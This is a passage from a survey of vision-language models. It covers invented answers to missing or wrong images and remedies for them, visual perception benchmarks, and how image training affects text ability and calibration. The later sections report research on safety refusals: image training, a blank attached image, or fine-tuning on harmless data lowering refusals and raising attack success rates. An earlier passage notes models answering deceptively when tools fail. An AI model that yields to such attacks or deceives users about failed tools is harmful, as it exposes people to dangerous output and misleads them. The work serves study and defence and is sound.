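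| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 77.3 | 0.4 |

False abstention is the share of questions with the right image that the model fails to answer. Training on right images alone more than doubled the mirage rate. The very short answers in the training data may have contributed, since they leave no room for doubt. When the team added black images, the model declined every black image but still produced mirages for 91.6% of the wrong images. Training on unanswerable questions about right images also taught the model little about wrong ones. The model mostly learned to decline the kinds of input covered in its training. A developer who fine-tunes the medicine app's model only on readable labels and correct doses could therefore make it more likely to invent a dose.

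The wrong images don't need careful selection, because random ones worked equally well (5.8%). The first stage may also be unnecessary. On the same development questions, using both stages gave a mirage rate of 6.0% with 29.2% false abstention, no better than the second stage alone. On MMStar, a benchmark the team had not used for training, using both stages did slightly better than using only the second (5.2% compared with 7.3%).

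The improved models also give fewer useful answers. Across four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed, false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run on InternVL3-8B that failed to answer 44.3% of the questions with the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A developer can adjust the balance after training by lowering the score of the token that begins the declining reply. In one run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

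TIDE held up well when the prompt demanded a direct answer. That instruction raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. TIDE was less robust to further training. When the two stages were run in reverse order on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the contrast stage, which changes only the projector, undid much of what the model had learned, and the mirage rate ended above 50%. Gemma-3-12B kept its low rate in the same test. A developer therefore has to test for mirages again after any later training, even if that training doesn't change the language model.

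OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead of fixed replies to train GPT-5 Thinking to admit when part of a request was missing. It also rewarded such admissions on coding tasks that lacked network access or hardware, and on tasks where web tools returned errors. With broken browsing tools, GPT-5 Thinking answered deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3, and its CharXiv results with missing charts improved similarly. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline, GPT-5 Thinking declined 53%, compared with o3's 44%. The gains were larger on the tests that most resembled the training. A model that declined too often would also do well on all these measures, so they don't show how many useful answers were lost because of the training.

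### Checking answers at run time

A developer who can't retrain a model can still check its answers before they reach the user. Asadi and colleagues suggest asking the same question again without the image. If the answer stays the same, the image probably had little effect on it.

*MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a system that interprets ECGs, heart ultrasound and heart MRI. A coordinating program sends questions to three small specialist models. According to the project's code page (AshleyLab, *MARCUS*, 2026), the program sends each question in three wordings and once more without the image. It then computes a confidence score, which is high when the three answers agree and differ from the answer given without the image. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

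AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asadi and colleagues credit the check for this result, because the specialist models produce mirages when they run alone. Each question takes at least four model calls, which is affordable with 3-billion-parameter specialists but would roughly quadruple the cost of using a large commercial model.

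The comparison can also reject a correct reading that matches the model's guess. Agreement between answers to reworded questions is weak evidence too, because a model can invent the same detail every time. Miah and colleagues tested such checks using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a valid question-image pair a better score than an invalid one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Agreement across four rewordings scored 0.55, and a measure based on 11 sampled answers scored 0.61.

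Miah and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TIDE, developed a detector that can run before the model answers. It uses CLIP to compare the question with each patch of the image, layer by layer. In a valid question-image pair, the patches that match the question best tend to match it more closely in later layers. The detector combines this trend with the overall similarity between the question and the image into a score, and blocks pairs that score low.

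Their mirage rates must be converted before they can be compared with others, because they are percentages of all samples, including those with the right image. Three quarters of the samples were invalid inputs, with a blank or wrong image, so a model that answered everything would score 75%. The rates of 57.3% to 75.0% before any remedy mean that models answered between 76% and 100% of the invalid inputs. The judge checked only for signs of uncertainty, so these figures include replies that correctly described the wrong image. The detector lowered the rate to 7.5%, or 10% of invalid inputs, and sorted 83.5% of all samples correctly. That leaves errors on another 9% of samples. If these were all valid pairs that it blocked, it rejected 36% of the right images.

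An expanded version also uses pixel statistics and the model's judgment of whether the image fits the question. It sorted up to 88.4% of samples correctly and took about 6% longer than running the model alone.

Ahmed and colleagues compared several remedies on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same questions:

| Remedy | Mirage rate (%) | False abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0 | 29.2 |
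| Similarity check with SigLIP, a network like CLIP | 6.0 | 25.8 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 5.4 | 38.2 |
| Instruction to abstain when the image doesn't fit | 7.0 | 38.0 |
| Instruction to judge the image first, then answer | 0.8 | 71.4 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a simple SigLIP similarity check stopped mirages as well as TIDE training did. But accuracy on valid images was higher with TIDE, at 45.4% compared with 38.4% for the check and 55.2% for the original model. A check can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had the lowest mirage rate to begin with. In 13 comparable runs across the full set of models, with false abstention held equal, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in nine and the SigLIP check in one.

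Instructions are easy to try, but their effect depends heavily on the model. When Miah and colleagues asked models to classify the image before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 15% of the invalid inputs, GPT-5.4 accepted about 24%, and BLIP2, the weakest model, accepted all of them.

### The wrong image of the right kind

Some invalid inputs are easy to catch. The medicine app's own code can stop a request that has no image attached, and simple pixel statistics detect nearly all blank images. Images from a different field are also fairly easy to catch. After TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for an average of 0.4% of black images and 3.5% of images from another field.

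For wrong images of the right kind, the average fell from 37.5% but was still 24.4%. All 15 training runs showed the same order of difficulty, from black images as the easiest to wrong images of the right kind as the hardest. The two annotators also found the hardest cases difficult, disagreeing on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 black images.

Chest X-rays are the extreme case. On ReXVQA's X-ray questions, Miah and colleagues' CLIP-based score detected wrong X-rays with an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. When they trained their expanded detector on nine fields and tested it on ReXVQA, its mirage rate was 24.4% of all samples, almost exactly the rate it would have had by accepting every wrong X-ray and blocking everything else.

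Asking again without the image doesn't detect a wrong image. If a hospital's software attaches another patient's ECG, the model may base its answer entirely on that ECG. The answer would change when the ECG was removed, so it would pass the comparison. *MARCUS* could therefore have a mirage rate of zero for missing images and still report findings from the wrong patient's ECG.

In some cases, no model could tell from the question and image alone that the image belongs to the wrong person. "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" fits any patient's chest X-ray. A question about how many tablets are safe in a day also fits a photo of someone else's medicine bottle, since that bottle shows a dose too. The model lacks information about whose image it is, so the software has to match the patient's name or record number to the file before the model receives it.

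## Tests of how well models with vision see

Even if the medicine app uses a model with vision and receives the right photo, the model can still misread the label. An ordinary eye test wouldn't reveal this. GPT-4o, one of the leading vision-language models of 2024, did very well on optometrists' charts, in which each symbol stands alone. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) therefore drew images in which simple shapes cross, overlap or nearly touch.

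### Circles, lines and letters

The BlindTest benchmark has seven tasks. They include telling whether two circles touch, counting how often two lines cross, naming the letter in a word that has a red oval around it, and counting the routes between two stations on a small subway map. Four commercial models averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 77.84%. The researchers expect people to score 100%.

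A single model's scores varied widely between tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about the two circles 93.62% of the time, but it counted overlapping circles correctly only 20.25% of the time, about the same as guessing. All four models could read the word and recognize the oval separately, yet on average they named the circled letter correctly only 79% of the time. Most models improved when the researchers moved the shapes apart, some to nearly 100%. Enlarging the images hardly changed the scores for crossing lines, so low resolution was probably not the main cause of those errors.

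Those four models are long out of date. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists April 2026 scores only for small models. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 61.9%, slightly above the 2024 average for the big commercial models, and GPT-5 Nano scored 40.2%. The comparison is rough because the test setups may differ from the original.

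### Puzzles for young children

In January 2026, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of basic perception, with 388 picture puzzles of 22 types based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The test excludes pictures that depend on reading or cultural knowledge. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, so models gain less from the blind guessing that inflates scores on other benchmarks.

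Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the whole set. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some puzzle types.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count matching patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Find the identical figure | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
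| Observe tangled lines | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Connect items along lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Choose the view from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| Count stacked 3D blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so small differences between models on one type mean little. The gaps between models and adults are far too large for the small number of questions to explain.

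Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school population, and 20 questions is a small sample, so the result with adults is much better supported than any claim that a model sees as well as a child of a certain age.

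In one puzzle, three winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to colored bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in words, switched lines at a crossing, and assigned the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn shapes into descriptions, and a description can't specify the exact course of a curve. They infer this from the models' written reasoning and did not examine the models' internal vectors.

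Another of their experiments gives this explanation only weak support. If the only problem were having to use words, a model that draws its answer should do better. They asked three image generators to mark the solution on the picture. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze. But image generators have their own weaknesses, and the questions and scoring also differed.

The models have improved since. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many picture problems that the best models of 2025 had failed. It still put their geometric reasoning at the level of young children. The problems were a journalist's own set, so the results are weaker evidence of the size of the improvement than a repeat of BabyVision would be.

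### Clocks and gauges

ClockBench tests clock reading with 180 analog clocks, 37 of which show impossible times that a model should reject. When it launched in 2025, people scored 89.1% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, reports a top model score of 50.6%, by GPT-5.4.

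Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve scores on these tests. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the standard version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4%, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. Developers train such versions differently, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the lower score. On BabyVision, the reasoning version scored slightly higher than the standard one, at 22.2% compared with 19.5%.

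*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a post on the blog synthsentience, offers a more specific explanation for some of the errors. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but often failed when the tip stopped short, because they then had to extend its line in the right direction. The short hour hand on a clock causes this problem. According to the post, pressure gauges and speedometers would probably cause it too, so it would be useful for developers of inspection tools to test for it.

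### The newest models

The most comparable results for models from late 2026 come from charts. Chartography, a test by the data company Surge AI, uses specialized graphics such as survival curves from medical trials, contour maps and candlestick charts of prices. It tests sight, knowledge of these formats and reasoning about them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 73.4% for Fable 5.2, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra, all without tools.

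Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 44.8%, so Anthropic's model gained almost 29 points in one release. The order of the top three is much less certain, because the gaps between them are only about as large as the differences between Surge AI's figures and Anthropic's. Surge AI's scores are 1.4 points higher for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 points higher for Claude Opus 5.5. The results include no human score, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining quarter a trained professional would get right.

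Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, runs a broader comparison. On November 10, its *Vision Evals* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an average of 89.4% over five tasks, including counting and reading print. Fable 5.2 averaged 86.5%. On November 27, Roboflow (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra 78.0% and GPT-6 Astra 71.4%, but these averages cover only two tasks, finding objects and reading print, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

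### Whether the encoder or the language model fails

A model can misread an image because the encoder's vectors no longer contain a detail or because the language model fails to use a detail that they do contain. If a digit has left no trace in the vectors, no language model can recover it, by the same inequality that limits captions, and the developer would need a sharper image or a better encoder. If the vectors do contain the digit, more training or a different way of presenting the image might be enough to fix the error.

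Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of two small open models to test whether the vectors contained the visual information needed for the tasks. The probes judged the two circles and counted the crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, both before and after the projector, so neither the encoder nor the projector had lost the information. The researchers conclude that the language models failed to turn it into the right words.

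The evidence is strong for these two tasks. But a probe learns to answer one question about one kind of drawing, while a language model has to find whatever detail a user asks about. The drawings were also large and clean, so the result doesn't apply to small print in a photo that software has shrunk. Outsiders also can't run such probes on closed models like GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a similar split with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as animals with three legs and altered flags. Probes could recover the correct information from the encoder's output, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention fell on the altered parts, yet the models still miscounted. The paper attributes this to memorized knowledge overriding the picture. A model might make the same error with a medicine label that lists an unusual dose, and report the drug's usual dose instead.

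Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined models' attention using questions about images in which people had marked the region that contains the answer. In the models' early layers, attention went mostly to the text. In deeper layers, it concentrated on small parts of the image, usually the marked region, even when the final answer was wrong.

The researchers then used this attention to edit the image. They chose the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the human marks, averaged the attention that each patch received in those layers, and smoothed the result into a map with a value e for every pixel. Each pixel's new brightness was

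new = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old

so an area with no attention lost half its brightness, while an area with the most attention stayed as it was. The model then answered again from the edited picture. Across eight open models and four sets of questions about documents and other images with text, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points. Merely instructing the models to attend to the evidence changed their scores by less than a point.

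For four of the eight models, including the one with the largest gain, the experiment used an attention map from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of technical problems. The other four, which used their own attention, still gained 5.5 points on average. A more serious limitation is that attention to the right place doesn't mean that the vectors there are accurate. If the encoder had blurred an "8" into a "3", the model could attend to the right patch and still answer "3". Darkening the background also changes the encoder's input, so part of the gain may come from better vectors.

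Researchers can also remove some of the visual information. *Seeing without Looking* describes a method that randomly drops 25%, 50% or 75% of the image tokens after the projector and before the language model. Stable accuracy would not prove that the model ignores the image, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches, and the remaining tokens may still describe much of what the missing ones showed.

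Changing the pixels avoids this problem, because the encoder never receives the removed parts. *Seeing without Looking* blacked out parts of the photos for 300 yes-or-no questions from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a certain object is in a photo. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97.0% on the original photos, 86.3% with the top half blacked out, 77.0% with three quarters blacked out and 50.3% with the whole photo blacked out. The model clearly used the photos, since its accuracy fell as more of each photo was removed.

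In a more targeted version, the researchers altered only the object in question. When the right answer was "yes", the average probability of "yes" was 93% with the original photo and 77% after they blacked out the object's exact shape, which left a silhouette. It was 61% when they blacked out the whole box around the object, and 60% when they used an image editor to replace the object with a different one. The rest of the scene was evidently enough to suggest the object. A model that relies on the scene this way could also overlook a hazard that wouldn't normally be there.

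The questions also allowed the answer "unknown". When the photos were three quarters random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" 81% of the time, correctly 15% of the time and wrongly 4% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B never answered "unknown", and was right 69.7% of the time and wrong 30% of the time. The smaller model therefore had much higher accuracy even though it gave far more wrong answers.

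### From an average to a particular use

On the OCR part of Roboflow's November 27 results, which covers reading print, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% overall. It scored 95.9% when it had to transcribe text, but only 60.9% when it had to report a single value from an image. With a higher reasoning setting, its score on single values was slightly lower, at 59.6%. The overall score would lead a developer who wants to digitize letters to underestimate the model, and one who wants to read off single numbers to overestimate it.

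Many tasks also need several readings to be right. Suppose the medicine app has to read four numbers from a label: the strength of a tablet, the tablets per dose, the hours between doses and the daily maximum. If each reading is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is p⁴.

| Chance that one reading is right | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|
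| 95.9% (GPT-6 Astra's transcription score) | 85% |
| 77.8% (its average for reading print) | 37% |
| 60.9% (its score for single values) | 14% |

Roboflow's images are not medicine labels, and its transcription score may give credit for partly correct text, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict how the app would perform. The errors may not be independent either. A blurred photo can spoil all four numbers together, which leaves more of the other photos entirely correct. Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of four correct readings must lie between

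1 − 4(1 − p) and p

or between zero and p if the first expression is negative. With p = 95.9%, that means between 83.6% and 95.9%. With p = 60.9%, at least 39% of labels would contain an error even in the most favorable case.

To get all four numbers right on 99% of labels, assuming independent errors, the app would need to read each number correctly with probability 0.99^(1/4), or about 99.75%, which is one error in 400 readings. A test on a few dozen photos can't establish an error rate that low. The developer would need about 1,200 independent readings of typical photos without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 400.

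## Comparisons of models before and after image training

A developer who adds vision to a language model usually changes the model's own weights in the process. The medicine app might then answer a typed question about a drug differently than before, even when nobody attaches a photo. To measure this, researchers give the same text tasks to the same language model before and after image training:

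change = score after image training − score before image training

Neither version receives an image, so image content can't affect the result. Adding the projector to GLM-5.3 causes no change, because the model's own weights stayed the same.

Outsiders can compare a model before and after image training only if they have the weights of both versions. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) calls two such versions a minimal pair, and found suitable pairs in only three model families: Qwen-VL, Mistral's Pixtral and LLaVA. Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023 built from Vicuna, a text-only chat model. Some other studies compare different inputs to a single model, or start from a model that already has vision. These studies can help explain a change, but they can't measure how much of it image training caused.

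Even when two models differ only in image training, comparing them can't show whether the images or the additional training caused a difference in their results. A stricter test needs a third version trained for equally long on text without images.

### Text ability

The results for text ability differ widely, even for the same pair of models. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave the text-only 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 Chat the same image training as LLaVA. It averaged 51.4% over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages both before and after the training. It gained 2.9 points on trivia questions and lost 1.5 in mathematics.

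*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vicuna lost 6.5 points on tests of exam knowledge and instruction following when it was trained on images to become LLaVA-1.5. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 14.1 points for the same pair on multiple-choice exam and science questions, from 53.9% to 39.8%. The size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on the choice of test, and possibly also on how the researchers extract an answer from each model.

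Larger models seem to lose less. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna lost 4.8 points in Zong's comparison. *VILA* (2023) reports a small loss on text tests for a model with 7 billion parameters and a slight gain for one with 13 billion.

Irmiger and colleagues found that ordinary text protects language skills when they compared models trained on mixtures with 60%, 80% and 90% image tokens, using five tests of common sense and school science. Each model trained on about 24 billion image tokens, so the 60% mixture also contained about 16 billion text tokens and the 90% mixture fewer than 3 billion. The proportion and amount of text rose together, so either could explain the benefit.

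Some developers report that images improve a model's handling of text. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2.5 compares three training schedules, each with images making up a tenth of all tokens. One mixes images in from the start, one adds them halfway through, and one saves them for the last fifth of training, where they make up half the tokens. The model trained on images from the start scored 45.5% on text knowledge, compared with 43.1% for the model that got them last, and it also did better on every vision measure. The comparison doesn't show whether images help with text, because it has no model trained without them.

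Moonshot also tested K2.5 before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain amounts to only about four more correct answers. These results are good evidence that the visual stage did not harm these abilities, but weaker evidence that images caused the gains, because reinforcement learning on text might have raised the scores as much.

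Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of images, with opposite results. *Is Multimodal Vision Supervision Beneficial to Language?* (2023) compares text encoders trained on the same captions with and without the accompanying images. The encoders trained with images did worse on most language tasks. *See the Text* (2025) reports that a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, improved more on plain-text tests after fine-tuning on pictures of written instructions than after fine-tuning on the instructions as text. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the encoders were learning language from captions, while Qwen2.5-VL had already been trained on both text and images.

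A model can improve on a text test without gaining new knowledge. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared text-only models with closely matched versions trained on images, testing whether they know which categories things belong to, such as that a cat is an animal. The versions trained on images often answered these questions better, but the underlying knowledge hardly differed between the two. Image training had improved how the models used what they already knew.

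Damage can also appear only after repeated rounds of training. Colasurdo (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. After one round, the general-text measures stayed flat. After three consecutive rounds, perplexity on general text was ten to a hundred times or more that of the original model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a higher value means worse predictions. The training covered only one kind of output, and nothing prevented the other from changing. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth didn't prevent the collapse, but a constraint that limited changes to the untrained output did. A developer who tests text ability only after the first round of image training could miss such a collapse.

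### Calibration

The medicine app might show an answer only if the model gives it a probability of at least 80%. This rule is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

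ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about medicines. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

so confidence and accuracy differ by 11 points on average.

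Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions in Kim's comparison, it was 0.20 for Vicuna and 0.42 for LLaVA-1.5. Vicuna answered 54% of the questions correctly, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 40%. If both models were overconfident in every confidence group, Vicuna's average confidence was about 74% and LLaVA-1.5's was about 82%. Image training would then have made the model more confident as it became less accurate.

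The size of this effect depends on how confidence is estimated. With two other methods, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.12 and from 0.09 to 0.16. A second pair of models also differed much less. ECE was 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 for its vision-language counterpart, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image training, because only the vision-language model had instruction training.

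Kim and colleagues think that LLaVA's layers have adapted to image vectors and work badly without them. Another of their experiments supports this. LLaVA answered 88.3% of a set of questions about photos correctly when given the photos, but 72.3% when given only detailed written descriptions. The researchers then used an image generator to make new pictures from the descriptions. When given these pictures instead of the descriptions, LLaVA scored 84.4%, and its ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.15. A picture generated from a description adds no information about the original photo, so missing information can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. However, the generator may have helped by filling in typical details.

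As a remedy, the researchers trained a small module that converts a question into vectors like those of an image, without changing LLaVA itself. After training on 2,000 questions, the module raised accuracy on the exam and science questions from 39.8% to 62.2% and lowered the ECE to 0.04. LLaVA had therefore kept knowledge that its low score did not reflect. It is less clear that the module works by supplying an imagined picture, as the researchers propose. Random vectors and blank images didn't help when used in its place, but neither had been trained on the 2,000 questions. On one unfamiliar task with two possible answers, the module raised accuracy from 34% to 66%, but a model that switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other would show the same rise.

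A much simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. With a number chosen using 500 sample questions, it cut LLaVA's ECE from 0.42 to 0.095 without changing any answers. The medicine app's developer could do the same, but would have to choose the number again after each change to the model.

### Refusals of written requests

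Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Zong and colleagues tested whether models still refuse after image training by sending the same text requests to three language models and to the vision-language models that other developers had made from them. The requests came from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions, such as how to shoot a person, and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to shoot a photo. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse, before and after image training.

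| Models | AdvBench | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.3 → 6.5 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.4 → 2.1 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0 → 19.0 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

The models refused fewer harmful requests after image training, but they also refused fewer harmless ones. Signal detection theory can separate a worse ability to tell the two apart from a lower tendency to refuse anything. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, apply it to refusals. If a model refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share F of harmless ones, then

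separation = z(H) − z(F)

tendency to refuse = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The same formulas work for Zong's results. Vicuna 7B refused 90.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions and 26.0% of the safe ones, and LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 73.5% and 8.8%. The separation was 1.95 before image training and 1.98 after it, while the tendency to refuse fell from 0.33 to −0.36. Image training hardly affected how well the model distinguished the two kinds of question. It made the model more compliant with both.

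Harmful training data was partly responsible for LLaVA refusing fewer unsafe questions than Vicuna, the text-only model it was built from. Zong and colleagues removed 247 examples that a safety classifier had flagged in LLaVA's training data, then retrained the model. The 7-billion-parameter version failed to refuse 26.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions before the cleaning and 22.5% after it, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna.

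Lee, Kim and colleagues filtered both the text and the images before training Llama 2 Chat on them. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, still rose from 10.4% to 54.4% over two sets of written requests. Its refusals of safe XSTest questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. When the researchers trained Vicuna the same way, its attack success rate rose from 11.6% to 58.7%.

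Failure rates vary so much between tests that they can be reliably compared only within a study. LLaVA-1.5 7B had an attack success rate of 58.7% on Lee's written requests, many of which are disguised, but failed to refuse only 6.5% of the blunt instructions in AdvBench. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of the written requests in a third set, VLSafe.

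When Liu, Shang and colleagues attached the harmless pictures that accompany the VLSafe requests, LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.9% to 61.5%. A blank picture raised it almost as much, to 56.9%. The researchers treat the text-only result as the behavior of the original language model, Vicuna, but it comes from LLaVA, whose language weights had already changed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attaching an image to LLaVA, not the effect of image training on Vicuna.

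They also managed to undo most of the effect without any training. For each request, they computed how a meaningless picture shifts the model's internal vectors, and moved the vectors back:

h* = h(request, image) + α [h(request) − h(request, meaningless image)]

The correction reduced LLaVA's unsafe answers to 3.2%, while its score on science questions with images fell by only about two points, from 68.0% to 66.1%. LLaVA could evidently still refuse, but the presence of an image suppressed its refusals.

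### Fine-tuning on harmless text

Fine-tuning on harmless text alone also weakens refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took text-only models that answered almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary examples. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as examples picked because they conflicted with the safety training.

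These models also retained some of their safety training. Guo and colleagues converted the vectors in each layer into word probabilities and found that the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance was now stronger. Beginning the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase could cut the attack success rate by 50% with no further training, and a few safety examples restored refusals. Similarly, LLaVA could still separate harmful from harmless questions but refused fewer of both.

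Researchers disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Guo and colleagues trace it to the last layers. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that freezing layers 6 to 14 during image training reduced the loss of refusals, while freezing the layers above or below didn't help. The two groups used different models and training data, so both results could be right.

Training on audio can have a similar effect. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless audio examples raised the rate of successful attacks from single digits to as much as 87%.

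LLaVA's image training also included text conversations without pictures, so Zong's comparison mixes the effects of images and text even within its training data. To find out what the images add, someone would have to train Llama 2 Chat on LLaVA's questions and answers without the pictures, for the same number of steps, and compare its refusals with those of the usual version. Neither Lee's nor Zong's comparison includes such a version. Their results therefore show that image training as developers commonly do it can weaken refusals, but they don't show that the pictures are the cause.

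### Harmful and threatening images

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that already had vision, on photos of faces paired with racist questions and answers. They then tested it on 150 unrelated text prompts and 250 ordinary questions about other photos. Another model scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 100, and the researchers counted only the worst of three replies to each prompt. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.7 on the photo questions and 41.2 on the text prompts. The original model averaged 1.4 on the photo questions.

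Training on one narrow kind of harmful material therefore affected unrelated tasks, as earlier researchers had found with text-only models. The higher score with photos is harder to interpret because the photo questions differed from the text prompts and more closely resembled the training examples. A fairer test would use the same questions with and without a photo, and include a model trained on the racist conversations without the faces.

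Even at the lowest fine-tuning setting, which changed the fewest weights, the model scored 1.2 on text prompts but 39.1 on questions with photos. A developer who tested only with text would have found almost nothing wrong. The 39.1 needs checking, because the paper reports the same figure, with the same margin of error, for a different condition in which 10% of the training data was harmful.

Gulati and Raval then fine-tuned the damaged model on harmless examples. This reduced the misconduct without removing it.

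Training on threatening pictures seems to have had the opposite effect. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the abstracts of AI safety papers to generate 700 images of ominous scenes, with details such as warning signs and surveillance cameras. They wrote neutral questions about the images, such as "What does this image show?", and used GPT-4o-mini to produce factual answers. They then trained four vision-language models on the resulting 4,200 examples, none of which contained a refusal or a safety label. They report that attacks succeeded less often on three image-based tests, and that the models also refused fewer harmless requests. Before this training, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 had succeeded 68.7% of the time on average.

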